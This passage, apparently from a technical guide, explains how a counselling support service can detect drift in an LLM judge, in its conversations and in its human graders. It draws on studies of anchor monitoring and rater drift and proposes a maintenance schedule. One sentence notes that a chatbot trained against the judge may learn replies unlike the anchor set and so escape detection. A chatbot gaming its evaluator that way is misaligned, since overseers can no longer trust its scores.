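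The usual alternative is to run an ordinary significance test on the most recent results every time a new one arrives. Each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the risk adds up over repeated tests. When nothing had changed, this rolling test raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams of ratings for assistant replies and 67% of those for summaries, compared with 3% of both for Li's test.

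Li then replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was up to 0.07 more lenient on most criteria. On assistant replies, the monitor reported a changed judge in all 60 runs, typically about 500 items after the switch. Another comparison in the paper gives a detection rate of 97%, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the switch. On summaries, the monitor detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. It never attributed the change to the system, but this was partly guaranteed because the quality test detects only falling scores and the new judge was more lenient.

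A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test for the monitor because it also lowered the scores of ordinary replies. When the monitor allowed 300 extra items for the anchors to trigger an alarm, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on replies and in all 120 on summaries. In half of those runs the system had also got worse, but the rule still counts "judge" as the right answer. A service that gets this verdict therefore has to fix the judge and then check quality again.

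These results depend on having many anchors. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 items, the monitor detected only 7% of the switches to the more lenient model. When Li artificially made the judge's scores harsher, the monitor, using the same sparse set, wrongly attributed the change to the system in 98 of 120 runs on replies. Even the full set pools all topics, so the monitor could miss a judge that changed only on one topic, such as self-harm.

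### New kinds of conversation

Frozen anchors can't reveal a change in the conversations. Suppose a school begins referring pupils to the support service, and the judge mistakes their jokes for a lack of distress. The judge will grade every anchor as before, because none of the anchors involves such pupils. Training a chatbot against the judge can cause the same problem if the chatbot learns to write replies unlike any in the anchor set.

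Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, kept the judge's model fixed and changed what it graded. They used streams of 500 turns from German and English shopping chats that people had rated from 1 to 5, and abruptly changed the mix of ratings after turn 214. On the streams labelled Low-First, the error of a GPT judge whose prompt never changed fell from roughly 0.85 points to 0.6, calculated from the published percentages. The judge became more accurate although it had not changed, and a different mix could as easily have made it less accurate.

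The researchers also let several programs rewrite the judge's prompt at intervals, using the latest human ratings. One program rewrote only the rubric. Its prompt had 58% less error than the original just before the change, 12% more just after it, and 25% less by the end of the stream. The rewritten rubric was probably fitted too closely to the earlier turns. A service that rewrites its prompt after every bad week could have the same problem, so it should test each new prompt on the old anchors as well as the latest conversations.

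Rewriting the prompt when recent errors grew too large worked better than rewriting it on a timetable. The rubric-writing program's average error was 0.47 with a trigger based on the last 20 turns, compared with 0.53 on a timetable. But the experiment supplied a human rating for every turn immediately, which no counselling service can do. A service has to have people grade a random sample of new conversations, so it will notice changes later.

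### Experts and standards that move

Anchors also don't show when experts change their minds, because the frozen scores preserve the old standard. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports that people changed their criteria as they graded the output of language models, and calls this criteria drift. Although they needed criteria to grade, they had to grade some outputs before they knew what their criteria were. One participant gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

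When a supervisor changes a criterion, the change may be an improvement or a reaction to whatever they have just read. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that both experts and lay people revised their criteria after reading outputs, but it did not settle which of these explains the changes. The service can test a supervisor's new criterion on conversations other than the ones that prompted it. If the criterion still seems right, it probably belongs in the rubric.

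Experts can also become stricter or more lenient without meaning to, which researchers in educational testing call rater drift. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, measured it in a medical school's practical exam, where examiners scored videos of students in between live candidates. Some examiners scored a given video early in the session and others scored it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 when scored early and 18.6 when scored late. The exam's overall scores showed no such trend, so the drift was visible only because examiners had scored the same performances at different times. The direction isn't predictable, since earlier studies of similar exams found examiners growing more lenient in one case and stricter in another.

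Large testing programmes check for this by having people regrade old work. NAEP, the US national assessment of school pupils, mixes answers from an earlier year into its scorers' current work. NCES, the federal agency that runs it, expects scorers to agree with the earlier scores about as often as two scorers agreed with each other in the earlier year. The same rule would suit the support service. If its supervisors match their old grades much less often than they used to match each other, the way they grade has changed.

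Drift among trained scorers can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that several years of drift changed pupils' final scores by less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. The company sells scoring services, but the result is plausible for a programme that monitors its scorers closely. Two supervisors at a small clinic have less monitoring to keep their grading consistent.

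A revised professional guideline changes the standard openly and all at once. Suppose new guidance requires a helper who hears about suicidal thoughts to also ask whether the person has the means to act on them. An unchanged judge will keep matching the frozen scores while passing conversations that fail under the new guidance. If the service updates the judge's prompt, the judge's scores will start to differ from the frozen ones, and Li's monitor will flag the judge as changed even though it is now applying the right rule. In both cases, the supervisors have to regrade the anchors under the new guidance before the comparison is valid again.

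### A maintenance schedule for the support service

A video-streaming company runs a routine of this kind for a judge that checks short explanations of why a title was recommended. According to *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), at least three people label about 300 explanations every week, plus extra ones for new titles. An alert goes off if the judge's agreement with the majority is more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. When reviewers keep finding the same kind of problem, the company's writers revise the guidelines that the raters follow and the judge's rubric is based on. The routine raised no alert during a five-week trial, so nobody has yet seen how well the response to an alert works in live use.

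Its alert threshold gets looser as the raters disagree more, which is a greater risk in counselling. If three raters match the majority 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the standard deviation is 10 points, and a judge that matches the majority 60% of the time doesn't trigger the alert. A fixed limit based on the harm a wrong grade could do is safer.

The schedule below assumes a service with 10,000 conversations a month and 200 anchors, of which 100 are random, 50 are borderline and 50 contain severe failures. The sample sizes and triggers come from invented error rates, so another service would need to recalculate them using its own rates.

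| When | What to do | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before changing the model, prompt or software | Score all anchors twice with each version | Lost resolution, changed order or changed level | Withhold, rescore or recalibrate |
| Every week | Re-score all 200 anchors | A net change of 10 grades on any criterion, or a severe failure that the judge used to catch and now misses twice | Stop reporting scores and run the audit |
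| Every month | Supervisors grade 100 random new conversations blind | Over three months, the gap between judge and supervisors is 10 points from its baseline | Regrade some anchors, then look for new kinds of conversation |
| When a new group reaches 5% of conversations | Supervisors grade 30 of them | The judge is wrong on 10 or more | Send that group to a person until the judge is fixed |
| Every six months | Supervisors regrade 60 anchors, hidden among new conversations | A net change of 6 grades on any criterion | Discuss the rubric and regrade the full set |
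| When professional guidance changes | Rewrite the criterion and regrade all anchors on it | None needed | Start a new baseline |

The weekly trigger is based on the assumption that an unchanged judge flips 4% of its grades when it runs again, so about 8 of the 200 will differ in a typical week, roughly as many in one direction as the other. For any one criterion, 52 weekly checks would produce a false alarm in at most about 6% of years. An update that moved the pass rate by 8 points would set off the trigger in its first week about nine times out of ten. Weekly checks use fewer than half as many calls as re-scoring an anchor after every fifth conversation, but they give a slower warning. Li's monitor typically needed about 500 items, which this service would collect in a day and a half. A crisis line might prefer the faster warning even though it requires more calls.

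Detecting the smallest shifts requires the full anchor set. In Sunkavalli's study, re-scoring 20 essays detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change required about 100 essays.

The monthly sample is small because experts' time is expensive, so the trigger has to be set to respond only to large changes. If the judge and supervisors usually disagree on 17.5% of conversations, a difference of 10 points between two samples of 300 is about three standard errors. With three months of grades, the trigger would catch the doubled gap described at the start of this section about three times in four. The same grades keep the correction for the judge's errors up to date. For a new group, the judge would normally be wrong on about 5 of 30 conversations. If it were wrong on 40% of the group's conversations, it would reach the limit of 10 errors about four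 times in five.

The six-monthly check assumes that supervisors change their own grade on 10% of repeats, so about 6 of the 60 will differ, again in both directions. A net change of 6 would happen by chance in about one check in 40. Because the anchors are a stratified sample, the service has to reweight them before using them to estimate overall agreement. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that the usual statistics can mislead without reweighting, whether people or programs do the scoring.

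When several alarms go off together, the service should deal with the weekly one first, because the monthly gap can't be interpreted if the judge has changed. A changed judge also puts every score since the last clean check in doubt. If its scores have shifted up or down but it still ranks conversations in the same order, the service can calibrate each version separately and keep its trend line. In Sunkavalli's study, this removed the false 133-point decline on average, although any one school could still be off by about 13 points. If the order has changed, the service has to regrade the old conversations with the new judge. After new professional guidance, the service should end the trend line and start a new one. It should keep both sets of anchor grades so that anyone can see how much of the difference came from the new guidance.
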